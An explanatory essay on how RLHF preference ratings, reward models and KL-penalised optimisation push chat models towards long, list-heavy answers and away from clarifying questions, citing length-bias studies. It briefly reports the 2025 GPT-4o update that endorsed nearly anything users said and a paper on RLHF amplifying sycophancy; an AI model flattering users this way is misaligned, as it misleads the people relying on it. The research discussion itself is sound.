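# Why chat models give long, all-in-one answers: the effect of human preference ratings

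## How human comparisons train a chat model

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model trained to hold a conversation. Developers shape its answers partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two candidate answers to the same message and mark the better one. Training then moves the model towards the kind of answer that people pick. Chat models often give long, confident answers that cover every possible reading of a question, where a person might reply briefly or ask what the other person meant. One possible explanation is that the people comparing answers usually judge them on a single message at a time.

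The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" Neither includes a question about what is keeping the person awake. The short one, in the style of an early language model, is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day, and a quiet, dark bedroom. The long one has a title, a goal, three things to do tonight, three daily habits with a reason for each, a one-line version for anyone who wants a simple rule, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

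Suppose a rater, meaning a person paid to judge model answers for training, prefers the long answer. The resulting record contains the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reason. The record is the same whether the rater liked the advice about morning light, the headings or simply the amount of text. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be preferred to the other one on the screen, and both may be wrong. One such record changes a model very little, but developers collect tens of thousands of them, sometimes a million.

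### From comparisons to a finished model

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, answers in two sentences. Training after pre-training made the answer much shorter in this example, so it does not always make answers longer.

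Developers then train the model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with answers written by their raters. The model learns to match each given answer token by token, and the training includes no examples of worse answers to avoid.

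Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each pair of answers in a ranking gives one comparison, so a ranking of four answers gives 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so in roughly one comparison out of four, a different rater would have chosen the other answer.

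No developer can ask a person about every answer that a model produces during training, so a reward model takes the rater's place. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number for an answer instead of a next token. Write R(A) for the score of answer A to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired contests, links scores to choices:

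P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the two scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A scores 0.2 higher, it has about a 55% chance of winning, and if it scores 1 higher, it has about a 73% chance. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. This penalty is about 0.60 when the chosen answer scores 0.2 higher than the other, and about 0.80 when it scores 0.2 lower. If raters pick the long sleep answer over the short one 55 times in 100, a difference of 0.2 fits their choices best.

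The last step is optimisation. The chat model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average of R(answer) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. It measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model at the start, and the constant β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it was trained on, and without a penalty the chat model may end up giving only a handful of high-scoring answers. They also show that the best model under this objective gives each answer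 its starting probability multiplied by exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. When β is small, modest differences in score therefore change the probabilities a lot.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues propose, rearranges this solution to express an answer's reward in terms of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. Developers put that ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the chat model directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the starting model keeps the KL constraint in place implicitly. DPO is much easier to implement, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models. The choice of method matters less for long answers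 than it may seem, because both methods start from the same comparisons and a bias in those comparisons can reach the model through either one.

Training recipes have become more elaborate since InstructGPT. Tülu 3 used about a million supervised fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek R1, a model trained mainly on reasoning problems, used preference reward models only in its final stage. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. Lambert still describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style, and reports that in Tülu 3 it substantially increased what he calls chattiness. In *Lecture 9* of the course that goes with the book, he compares three models before and after this stage on 16 shared prompts. Before it,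 answers tend to be a single block of prose. Afterwards they keep the same facts but open with a definition and use headers and numbered lists. The sample is small and all three models come from one institute, but the change appears at the preference stage, which is consistent with the explanation that preference ratings shape how models answer.

### What exactly gets a rating

The rater judges one message, seeing the prompt and any earlier turns but no later ones. Ouyang and colleagues call their training set-up a "bandit environment", which presents a prompt, takes one answer, returns a score and ends the episode. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the learner faces next, and rewards accumulate over many steps. Lambert notes that in standard RLHF, the next prompt instead comes from a dataset and does not depend on the answer just given.

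A third reply to the sleep question might be, "Do you have trouble falling asleep, or do you wake up in the night?" A rater has to compare that question alone with a page of usable advice, without seeing the user's answer or the better advice it would have made possible.

Two features of the InstructGPT data probably made this worse. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what each prompt's writer wanted and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear, so some of the requests that most needed a clarifying question will have been left out. The raters had not written the customers' prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that a rater's reading could differ from what the user intended. Chat made up only 8.4% of the customer prompts used for the reward model, while requests to generate text made up 45.6%.

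Showing the rater a longer conversation does not solve the problem. With a multi-turn prompt, the rater still judges only the latest message, in light of the earlier turns. A multi-turn rating would also take into account how the conversation goes after that message. Developers have long used multi-turn prompts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes an interface that offered crowdworkers two responses at each of the model's turns. The worker chose one to continue the conversation with, and did this several times per dialogue. Workers could consider everything said so far, but they made each choice before the next turn existed. Workers who have to carry on with the chosen response may well think ahead, so their choices could reflect some concern for later turns, but the procedure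 did not require this.

According to Lambert, developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation. When they collect one at every turn, the dialogue usually continues from the chosen answer, and training commonly splits it into many separate prompts. Neither method rewards a message for leading to a useful result five turns later. Reinforcement learning over a whole conversation is possible in principle, and Lambert mentions it as a variation on the standard single-step method.

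Training also loses how strongly a rater prefers an answer. Anthropic's early raters marked their choices on an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer they rated better. A rater who barely preferred the longer answer therefore provided the same training signal as one who thought it far superior.

### Who does the rating, and by what standard

Lambert reports that paid professionals, usually hired through specialist vendors, still produce the preference data for the most popular models. Demand for comparisons in expert fields such as mathematics and coding is so high that developers have to book the work weeks ahead. A human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from an AI judge (a language model that compares answers in place of a person) costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisier than AI data but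 less systematically biased. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what mix of human and AI data the leading models are trained on.

AI judges increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a particular prompt. These can explicitly favour fuller answers. Lambert reprints one instruction for generating science rubrics that lists completeness among the aspects to score and describes it as strongly affecting quality, but includes conciseness only "if brevity is valued". If models trained on such rubrics give full answers, part of the cause is the designer's explicit choice rather than a rater's bias towards length.

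Users also contribute comparisons and ratings, by choosing between two answers in a chat product or by clicking thumbs up or down. Unlike paid raters, they know what they meant by the question, but their approval is still an unreliable guide. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a reward based on users' thumbs ratings, and the model began to endorse nearly anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the user signal had outweighed the main rewards, although offline tests looked good and users in trials preferred the new version.

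Designers also disagree about the role of raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's approach to InstructGPT with Anthropic's early work. OpenAI's researchers wanted raters to apply the researchers' preferences to new cases. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, and screened applicants for agreement with their own rankings, with 75% as a soft threshold. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" for themselves and selected them for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. In principle, a team using OpenAI's approach that disliked long answers could instruct raters to mark them down and drop those who kept choosing them. Under Anthropic's approach, the model would learn whatever the workers happened to like. Coyne adds that instructions are often too vague to establish whether raters should apply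 the company's standard, the community's or their own.

Combining raters' votes can strengthen a weak preference before reward model training begins. When several people judge the same pair of answers, designers can record the share of votes or only the majority verdict. If five raters judge independently and each has a 55% chance of favouring the long answer, the majority will favour it about 59% of the time. Coyne thinks a majority verdict is reasonable when raters stand in for the designers, since their disagreement is then noise, but inappropriate when the aim is to learn what a varied population prefers.

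### The argument in five premises

The explanation of long, all-in-one answers needs each of the following to be true.

1. Raters judge one message. The published accounts of InstructGPT and of Anthropic's early assistant support this directly. For current commercial models it is an inference from standard practice, because companies disclose little about how they collect preferences.

2. The fuller and more assured message tends to win. Lambert says that average users do prefer longer, complete answers on Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models. That observation leaves open whether length still wins when the content is equally good.

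3. The reward model learns length and assurance as stand-ins for quality. If long answers win because they are better, a reward model that scores them higher has made no mistake.

4. Optimisation enlarges the preference. A 55% leaning among raters would be harmless if the finished model leaned no further than they did.

5. What a message does for later turns carries no weight. Without this premise the argument might account for long answers, but it would not explain why a model so seldom asks a question first.

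## Completeness: why the fullest message wins when it is judged alone

In the 2024 podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Dwarkesh Patel remarked that chat models write more than some people want. He guessed that raters might prefer wordier answers, or that models might run on because the marker that ends a text seldom comes up in pre-training. Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, replied that there might be some biases in the labelling, and added that developers tend to train on one message at a time instead of the full interaction. If a rater sees only one message, he said, a bare clarifying question, or a brief reply that encourages the user to ask for more, will "look less complete than something that covers all possibilities".

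OpenAI had made part of this point when it launched ChatGPT. Its launch post listed among the model's limitations that it was "often excessively verbose" (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI blamed over-optimisation, meaning too much training against an imperfect reward model, and biases in the training data, since "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The next limitation was that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous query meant, when ideally it would have asked. OpenAI didn't link the two faults, but Schulman's remark provides a link, because rewarding answers for looking complete would produce both.

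Neither statement comes with data, and the two are not independent, because Schulman is the first person named in the launch post's acknowledgements. Still, the method OpenAI described fits his account. The company took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives to it and had trainers rank them. The conversation did not continue from any of the alternatives, so the trainers could not judge what each would have led to.

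### Three replies to one question

Suppose a user asks how to move photos to a new phone. The two phones may be the same brand (probability 0.5), the user may be changing brands (0.3), or the old phone may no longer turn on (0.2). A model could answer for the most likely situation in 60 words, ask which situation applies in 10 words, or cover all three in 400 words. Assume the rater has one of these situations in mind, gives 1 point to a message that deals with it, and subtracts 0.02 points per 100 words.

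| Message | Words | Chance of answering the rater's reading | Cost of reading | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the likeliest reading | 60 | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.488 |
| Clarifying question | 10 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Answer to all three readings | 400 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The long answer wins easily. The penalty for reading would have to be about seven times as large for the short answer to match it. Raising the penalty barely helps the question, which wins only if the penalty for reading 100 words exceeds the value of a correct answer. Impatience with long text might therefore lead models to give shorter answers, but it would not lead them to ask questions.

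The same arithmetic may explain why chat models add paragraphs for situations that hardly anyone is in. Another 150 words lower the score by 0.03 points, so covering one more situation raises the expected score whenever there is more than a 3% chance that the rater has it in mind.

The example assumes that every answer is correct, that advice in the middle of 400 words is as useful as the same advice on its own, and that answering a misinterpretation of the request does no harm beyond the time it takes to read. The most important assumption is that a clarifying question gets no credit, because the rater never sees the answer it would lead to. Scoring the whole conversation removes that assumption and can change the ranking.

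The pull towards completeness should also be stronger among people who judge strangers' prompts, as InstructGPT's raters did with customers' prompts, than among people who judge answers to their own questions. A rater who is thinking of two phones of the same brand slightly prefers the short answer, scoring it 0.988 against 0.92 for the long one. Raters who are thinking of either other situation strongly prefer the long one, but training on comparisons usually ignores how strong a preference is. If raters judging their own questions always picked the higher-scoring answer, each answer would win half the votes. A rater who cannot tell what the user meant has only the average scores to go by, and would pick the long answer every time. Real raters are less predictable, which reduces the difference between the two groups but should not remove it.

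### What a rater lacks, and what instructions can change

A rater has no photos to move and never finds out whether the transfer worked, so they have to imagine which message would have helped. It is easy to imagine being helped by a message that covers everything.

Raters probably mind reading a long answer less than users in a hurry do. Schulman made a related argument in his interview with Patel, that people who have to wait for the text to appear will want the model to get to the point, whereas people who get it all at once may not mind boilerplate they can skim. Raters who compare two finished texts get them all at once. But a 400-word answer usually makes many more claims than a 60-word one, so a rater with limited time will check a smaller share of them and is more likely to miss mistakes.

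Even a careful rater might mark down the clarifying question, because as a single message it is less complete. Schulman said some raters were at least as good at the work as OpenAI's own researchers, and much more careful. He suggested picturing the people who do odd jobs through Upwork, a freelancing site. Raters for scientific and technical tasks were more likely to be in India or other middle- and lower-middle-income countries, and those for English writing were more often in the United States.

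Written instructions can change what counts as the better message. OpenAI used them to deal with length before ChatGPT, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). The researchers worried that raters would systematically prefer longer summaries if they valued information over concision, so they told raters to treat each summary's length as a budget. Between a 100-token summary and a 200-token one, the better summary was the one that made better use of its own tokens.

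Under this rule, the researchers found that length had no significant effect on how good people thought a summary was. They also set hard limits on length, from 128 tokens for a single passage up to 384 for larger parts of a book, but summaries seldom reached them, so the limits probably don't fully explain the result. This suggests that raters' preference for length depends partly on what they think they are supposed to reward.

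In chat, a budget rule would help the 60-word photo answer, which uses its words well. It might even help the clarifying question, since asking which phones are involved is arguably the best use of ten words. But the rater would still have to guess how useful the question was, because the answer it leads to comes a turn later.

### Length, information and quality

The 400-word photo answer is longer than the 60-word one and contains more information, but it is slightly worse for a user with two phones of the same brand. Whether raters are biased depends on whether they are responding to length, amount of information, or usefulness to the user, and a count of how often they prefer the longer answer doesn't show which.

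Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separate two things that make an answer win. Desirability is the probability that a judge will accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity but, by definition, not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the prompt. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who knows the prompt. They assume that the quality a judge sees is proportional to the sum of the two.

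The researchers tested the idea with GPT-4 as both writer and judge, on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the result lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, although their information mass was similar to that of the originals. GPT-4's win rate rose when the researchers asked it for comprehensive answers and fell when they asked for brief ones. Prompting it for detail, relevance and logic raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

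Hu and colleagues conclude that length helps mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. If so, "length bias" is a misleading name for the whole effect, since a judge that only counted words would have rated the pasted answers highly. However, the evidence comes from an AI judge, and people do not always agree with AI judges. In one of the researchers' examples, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose the wordy answer and people chose the concise one.

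Information mass also doesn't account for whether the reader needs the information. Instructions for rescuing photos from a dead phone add just as much information mass when the reader's old phone still works. A rater and a user can therefore reasonably judge the same message differently. To a rater who doesn't know which situation applies, every extra case raises the chance that the message is useful, but most of the extra text is wasted on a user who does know.

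### What comparisons by people show

Researchers were correcting for length in human judgements well before ChatGPT existed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers had people rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. For one 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose summaries averaged 141 characters, each additional 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.63 points higher. A hundred characters is a very large change for these summaries, whose lengths had a standard deviation of 41 characters. A 41-character difference would correspond to about a quarter of a point.

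The researchers noted that the better length depends on how one trades conciseness against coverage, and they did not treat the preference for longer summaries as a mistake. A 141-character summary has to leave out most of a news article, so people had good reason to want more. To compare the systems at equal length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from which system had written each summary and how the two lengths compared. For summaries of the same length, the model predicted that people would prefer the system trained on human feedback to the one trained only on examples, at every length the researchers considered. Its advantage therefore did not come only from writing more.

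*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a later comparison of human and AI feedback, used a similar correction for length. The researchers acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because it assumes that the statistical model has accurately learned how length relates to preference. Before correction, summaries averaged 132 characters after supervised fine-tuning alone, 161 after preference training on human judgements and 164 after training on an AI judge's. People may like length, but replacing them with an AI judge did not make the summaries shorter.

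If longer answers win partly because they contain things people need, comparing answers at equal length removes some real quality along with any bias. So although a length-corrected result can show that something besides length matters, it can't show that raters were wrong to prefer longer answers.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen answer is the longer one in 58% of pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference data for chat answers. The paper attributes this to raters disproportionately favouring long outputs, but the figure is equally compatible with raters choosing the better answer, which happened to be longer slightly more often than not. Either way, the tendency is modest, equivalent to a score difference of about 0.32 in the Bradley-Terry formula.

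More recently, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, without deciding beforehand what to look for. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. They converted the difference between the two answers in each pair into a list of numbers, then trained a small neural network (a sparse autoencoder) to describe each difference with a few of 32 recurring features. A language model put the features into words, such as "uses emojis". They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning while holding the difference in word count fixed.

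The table gives their estimates for features about asking questions, brevity and detail. PRISM is a dataset of conversations in which people could raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. The Reddit data are comments that readers voted up or down.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice directly instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
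| HH-RLHF | Asks the user "why" as a follow-up | +4 |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives a verbose, detailed response | +2 |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5 |
| Arena | Asks clarifying questions or gives context or caveats first | −4 |
| Arena | Answers immediately without asking clarifying questions | −3 |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice without asking or elaborating | +31 |
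| Reddit | Gives a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 |
| Reddit | Does not ask follow-up questions | −9 |

The HH-RLHF and PRISM results mostly fit Schulman's account. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured an answer over a clarifying question by 7 points, and length alone does not explain this because word count was held fixed. However, they liked being asked why, and a feature that combined targeted questions with concrete suggestions and resources gained 6 points. They disliked generic requests to say more, so some of the penalty for asking may be due to poor questions.

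The results from the other two datasets are harder to explain simply. On Arena, asking first and answering immediately both have small negative estimates, but only 7 of the 22 features there passed the researchers' significance test, so both estimates are weak evidence. Reddit readers rewarded both concise advice and long explanations, and answers that asked no follow-up question did worse. A question might be more valuable on Reddit because the replies come from people who can be expected to return and continue the exchange, but Reddit differs from paid rating in too many other ways to be sure.

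Formatting had a much larger effect than asking. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate on Arena by 19 points at equal length. In Community Alignment, where people compared four answers from a single model, writing in prose instead of lists lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. A list shows at a glance how many things an answer covers, which fits OpenAI's observation about answers that "look more comprehensive". People may also prefer lists because they are easier to read.

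Community Alignment also includes annotators' written reasons for their choices, and one is close to what Schulman described. An annotator comparing answers about the language level a job requires praised the answer that gave one level for day-to-day work and a higher one for senior or research posts, and called another answer too strict. Across the dataset, though, answers framed as depending on the person's circumstances gained only about 1 point. This is an indirect measure of completeness, because an answer can say "it depends" without working through each case, but it gives little support to the idea that raters strongly reward coverage for its own sake.

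The method is also limited because its estimates are only correlations. On HH-RLHF, the source of the clearest result about clarifying questions, the features captured only 30% of the improvement over chance that a fully trained reward model achieved, compared with 93% on Arena. The features therefore leave out most of what influenced the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers.

A dataset can also measure a preference only if the candidate answers differ in that respect. None of the 31 features that the researchers could describe in Community Alignment concerns clarifying questions. If the candidates seldom ask anything, raters rarely get the chance to reward a good question, even if they would like one. A model trained on such comparisons could keep answering everything at once even if no rater preferred that.

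### Do people simply want the long answer?

Schulman also attributed part of chat models' style to what people like. Just before Schulman's remark about single messages, Patel had asked him why the models all have the same formal, bullet-pointed manner. Schulman replied that people like bullet points and structured responses, and often like "the big info dumps" that models give them. He thought it unclear how much of the style came from the particular design of the training and how much from what people actually want.

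There is a good case for the info dump. The user with the dead phone gets help immediately. The user with two phones of the same brand follows the steps under the first heading and needs only a few seconds to skip the rest. Replying to a clarifying question takes effort, and a user may not know the answer. For example, someone who has never looked at a backup setting cannot say whether the photos are backed up. A user who isn't sure what to ask may also learn from the cases that don't apply. On this view, the score of 0.92 in the photo example is correct, and raters are right to choose the long answer.

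Some evidence supports this view. Summaries with more room to cover an article got better ratings, and GPT-4 preferred answers with added information but not those with repeated text. Arena voters know what they meant by their questions and read the answers themselves, yet they still favour heavily structured answers. However, they don't have to rely on the answer afterwards, and a vote between two messages has the same main limitation as a paid rating.

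The most direct way to distinguish a bias toward length from a real wish for detail would be to show people two answers with the same information, one of them padded. If people chose the padded one, they would be favoring length itself. Hu and colleagues ran a version of this test with their pasted answers, but they used GPT-4 as the judge. Researchers could also give raters an actual task, let some work from the long answer and others from a short answer or a clarifying question, and record who finished and how long it took. If the answers that win comparisons were also the ones that helped people get their photos moved, it would be hard to call the preference a bias.

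The effect of the comparison format should be tested separately. The 60-word photo answer may look complete until a rater sees it next to the 400-word one, which makes the two missing cases obvious. Psychologists have long known of preference reversals, in which people choose A over B directly but give B the higher score when they rate each on a scale. If the long answer's advantage shrank when raters scored one answer at a time, part of it would come from putting the answers side by side.

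Those reversals belong to a larger body of research that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use in *Position* to challenge the assumption, shared by both sides, that raters have a preference to report. People asked for an opinion will often give one whether or not they hold it, or put one together from whatever is most noticeable at the time. The researchers accept that clear differences in quality probably draw stable judgements, but they are more worried about value-laden or ambiguous cases. Whether a message should be short or exhaustive seems plausibly to be one of those cases, and length is among the first things anyone notices about a text.

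In PRISM, the researchers found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a greeting and an offer of help. In 44 cases where a person gave exactly identical content very different scores, the researchers judged that the person probably had no preference in 25 and had probably constructed one on the spot in 14. They selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the proportions do not show how often people lack preferences overall.

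Inconsistency alone would not make answers longer. If raters without a real view chose at random, their votes would favour neither side and would only dilute everyone else's. Non-preferences would produce long answers only if people without a view leaned towards length. Ghafouri and colleagues found a lean of this general kind when people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Nobody appears to have split raters in this way to look at length, but it would be easy to do with any dataset that has repeated items. If the people who contradict themselves also choose the longer answer more often, they are probably using length as a shortcut. A preference that was just as strong among consistent raters would look more like a real wish for longer answers.

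Even that would not quite settle the matter, because "helpful" means different things to different people. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and that consistency checks cannot detect the difference. A rater who takes it to mean informative will choose the 400-word photo answer this week and again next month. That preference is real, but the person who is holding two phones and wants the photos moved may not share it.

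## How a reward model turns a slight preference into long answers

A slight preference among raters, such as choosing the longer of two answers 55 times in 100, can make a chat model's answers much longer. In published experiments, answers have sometimes doubled in length. Training can enlarge the preference in two steps. The reward model may rely on length much more heavily than the raters did, and optimisation then shifts nearly all of the chat model's answers towards higher scores, even when the difference in score is small.

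Researchers had noticed for years that answers grew longer after RLHF, and mostly blamed the reinforcement learning algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced most of the growth to the reward model instead. They used Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, and three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains long-form answers to general questions, and is the only set in which people directly compared two answers for training. Stack contains pairs of technical answers from the Stack Exchange sites, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, the losing one under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

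For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model, then optimised a fine-tuned Llama-7B against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes | Instructions to a language model |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model on new pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
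| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

### From the raters' choices to the reward model's scores

Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, measured the correlation between score and length, and averaged it over many prompts. The 0.72 on WebGPT therefore can't come from some questions needing longer answers than others.

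The correlation of 0.72 shows that little besides length was making the scores differ, but it doesn't measure how many points each extra token adds. If a reward model had learned only length, the correlation would be 1 even if each token added almost nothing to the score. Consistent with length's large role, always picking the longer answer would match the human choice in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, and the trained reward model matched it in only 61.5%. Raters presumably also weighed accuracy, clarity and relevance, but the scores did not reflect most of that. A reward model built on the larger Llama-2 13B was only marginally more accurate.

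Singhal and colleagues looked for the reason in how the reward models learned. They trained each model for five passes through its data. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the difference over the last four passes. A large positive average means the model scored the chosen answer much higher, and a large negative one means it scored the rejected answer much higher. For most pairs the average stayed close to zero, so the model had found almost nothing to separate the two answers.

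The researchers then grouped the pairs by this average and counted how often raters had preferred the longer answer in each group. That share rose steadily with the average. When the model confidently scored one answer higher, that answer was usually the longer one, whether raters had chosen it or rejected it. The researchers concluded that a small number of "easy" pairs, which follow the rule that longer is better, may have a disproportionate effect on what the model learns.

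Raters' reasons differ from pair to pair, so an adjustment that makes the reward model fit one choice often makes it fit the next one worse, and many adjustments cancel out. The model may still learn to prefer length because length differs in almost every pair and raters choose the longer answer slightly more often than the shorter one. In about 18,000 WebGPT training pairs, a rate of 55.7% means that raters chose the longer answer in about 2,000 more pairs than the shorter one.

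Three changes to the training data help test this account. In the first, the researchers discarded pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation (−0.13), but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy stayed at 61.9%, so a reward model can learn things other than length when the data make them clear enough. On RLCD, the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.

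Next, they trained on roughly half of the pairs, leaving out the easy ones, where the model had been confident. If easy pairs were the whole cause, the correlation should have dropped sharply. It did drop on Stack, to 0.31, but on WebGPT it fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. Easy pairs therefore explain at most part of the correlation on WebGPT, the one dataset with direct human ratings.

The third change added pairs in which an answer to the right question beat an answer to a different question. By design, these pairs taught nothing about length, but they gave the reward model another easy pattern to learn. The WebGPT correlation fell to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%. This suggests that length dominates partly because the other reasons behind people's choices are hard to learn, even from about 18,000 comparisons.

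### How optimisation enlarges a small difference in score

Even a reward model that gave length exactly the weight raters give it would lead to much longer answers. The reason is the factor exp(R/b) by which optimisation multiplies each answer's starting probability, with b standing for the KL weight β. Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and that the reward rises by a for each extra token, independently of everything else about the answer. After optimisation, the probability of an answer of length L is proportional to

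exp(−(L − m)² / 2s²) × exp(aL / b)

Completing the square in the exponent gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a new mean:

new mean length = m + a s² / b

Suppose a model's answers initially have a mean length of 200 tokens and a standard deviation, s, of 50. If raters prefer an answer with 100 extra tokens 55% of the time, the matching score difference is 0.2, so the score per extra token, a, is 0.002 and a s² is 5. Dividing a s² by a KL weight of 0.1 gives a 50-token increase in the mean, to 250. A weight of 0.04 gives a 125-token increase, to 325. These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to any real model.

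In the second case, more than 99% of the new answers are longer than the old average, yet the raters in the example would choose an average new answer over an average old one only about 56% of the time. Optimisation pushes every answer towards a higher score, rather than making 56% of answers long and leaving the rest short to match the raters' split. It stops when further change would add more to the KL penalty than to the reward.

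When both answers in a pair come from the starting model and the preference is slight, chosen answers are longer than rejected ones by about a s² tokens on average. In the example, that difference is only 5 tokens, which a reader would hardly notice. Optimisation divides it by b, so a weight of 0.1 makes it 10 times as large and a weight of 0.04 makes it 25 times as large.

The same reasoning applies to completeness itself. Suppose the starting model covers all three phone situations in 20% of its answers to the question about moving photos, and the reward model scores those answers 0.2 higher, again a 55% preference. Optimisation multiplies the odds of a complete answer by exp(0.2/b), where b is the weight. With a weight of 0.1, the share of complete answers rises from 20% to 65%, and with 0.04 it rises to 97%. A kind of message that the starting model writes only once in 1,000 answers gains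 much less. With the same advantage and a weight of 0.1, its share rises to only about 0.7%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version. The paper studies why models agree with users' false beliefs, but its theorem covers any measurable property of an answer. When optimisation is weak, the average of that property changes by the property's covariance with the reward, divided by the KL weight. For length, the change is again a s²/b, even if lengths are not normally distributed. With stronger optimisation, the result depends more on the few highest-scoring answers, so a property can become more common even though answers that have it score lower on average.

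Shapira and colleagues add that optimisation can amplify a bias but can't create one, so the bias must come from the learned reward. An experiment by Singhal and colleagues supports this for length. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, in which a short refusal is often the safer answer. Longer answers tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.3), and reinforcement learning with PPO against this reward model did not make answers longer.

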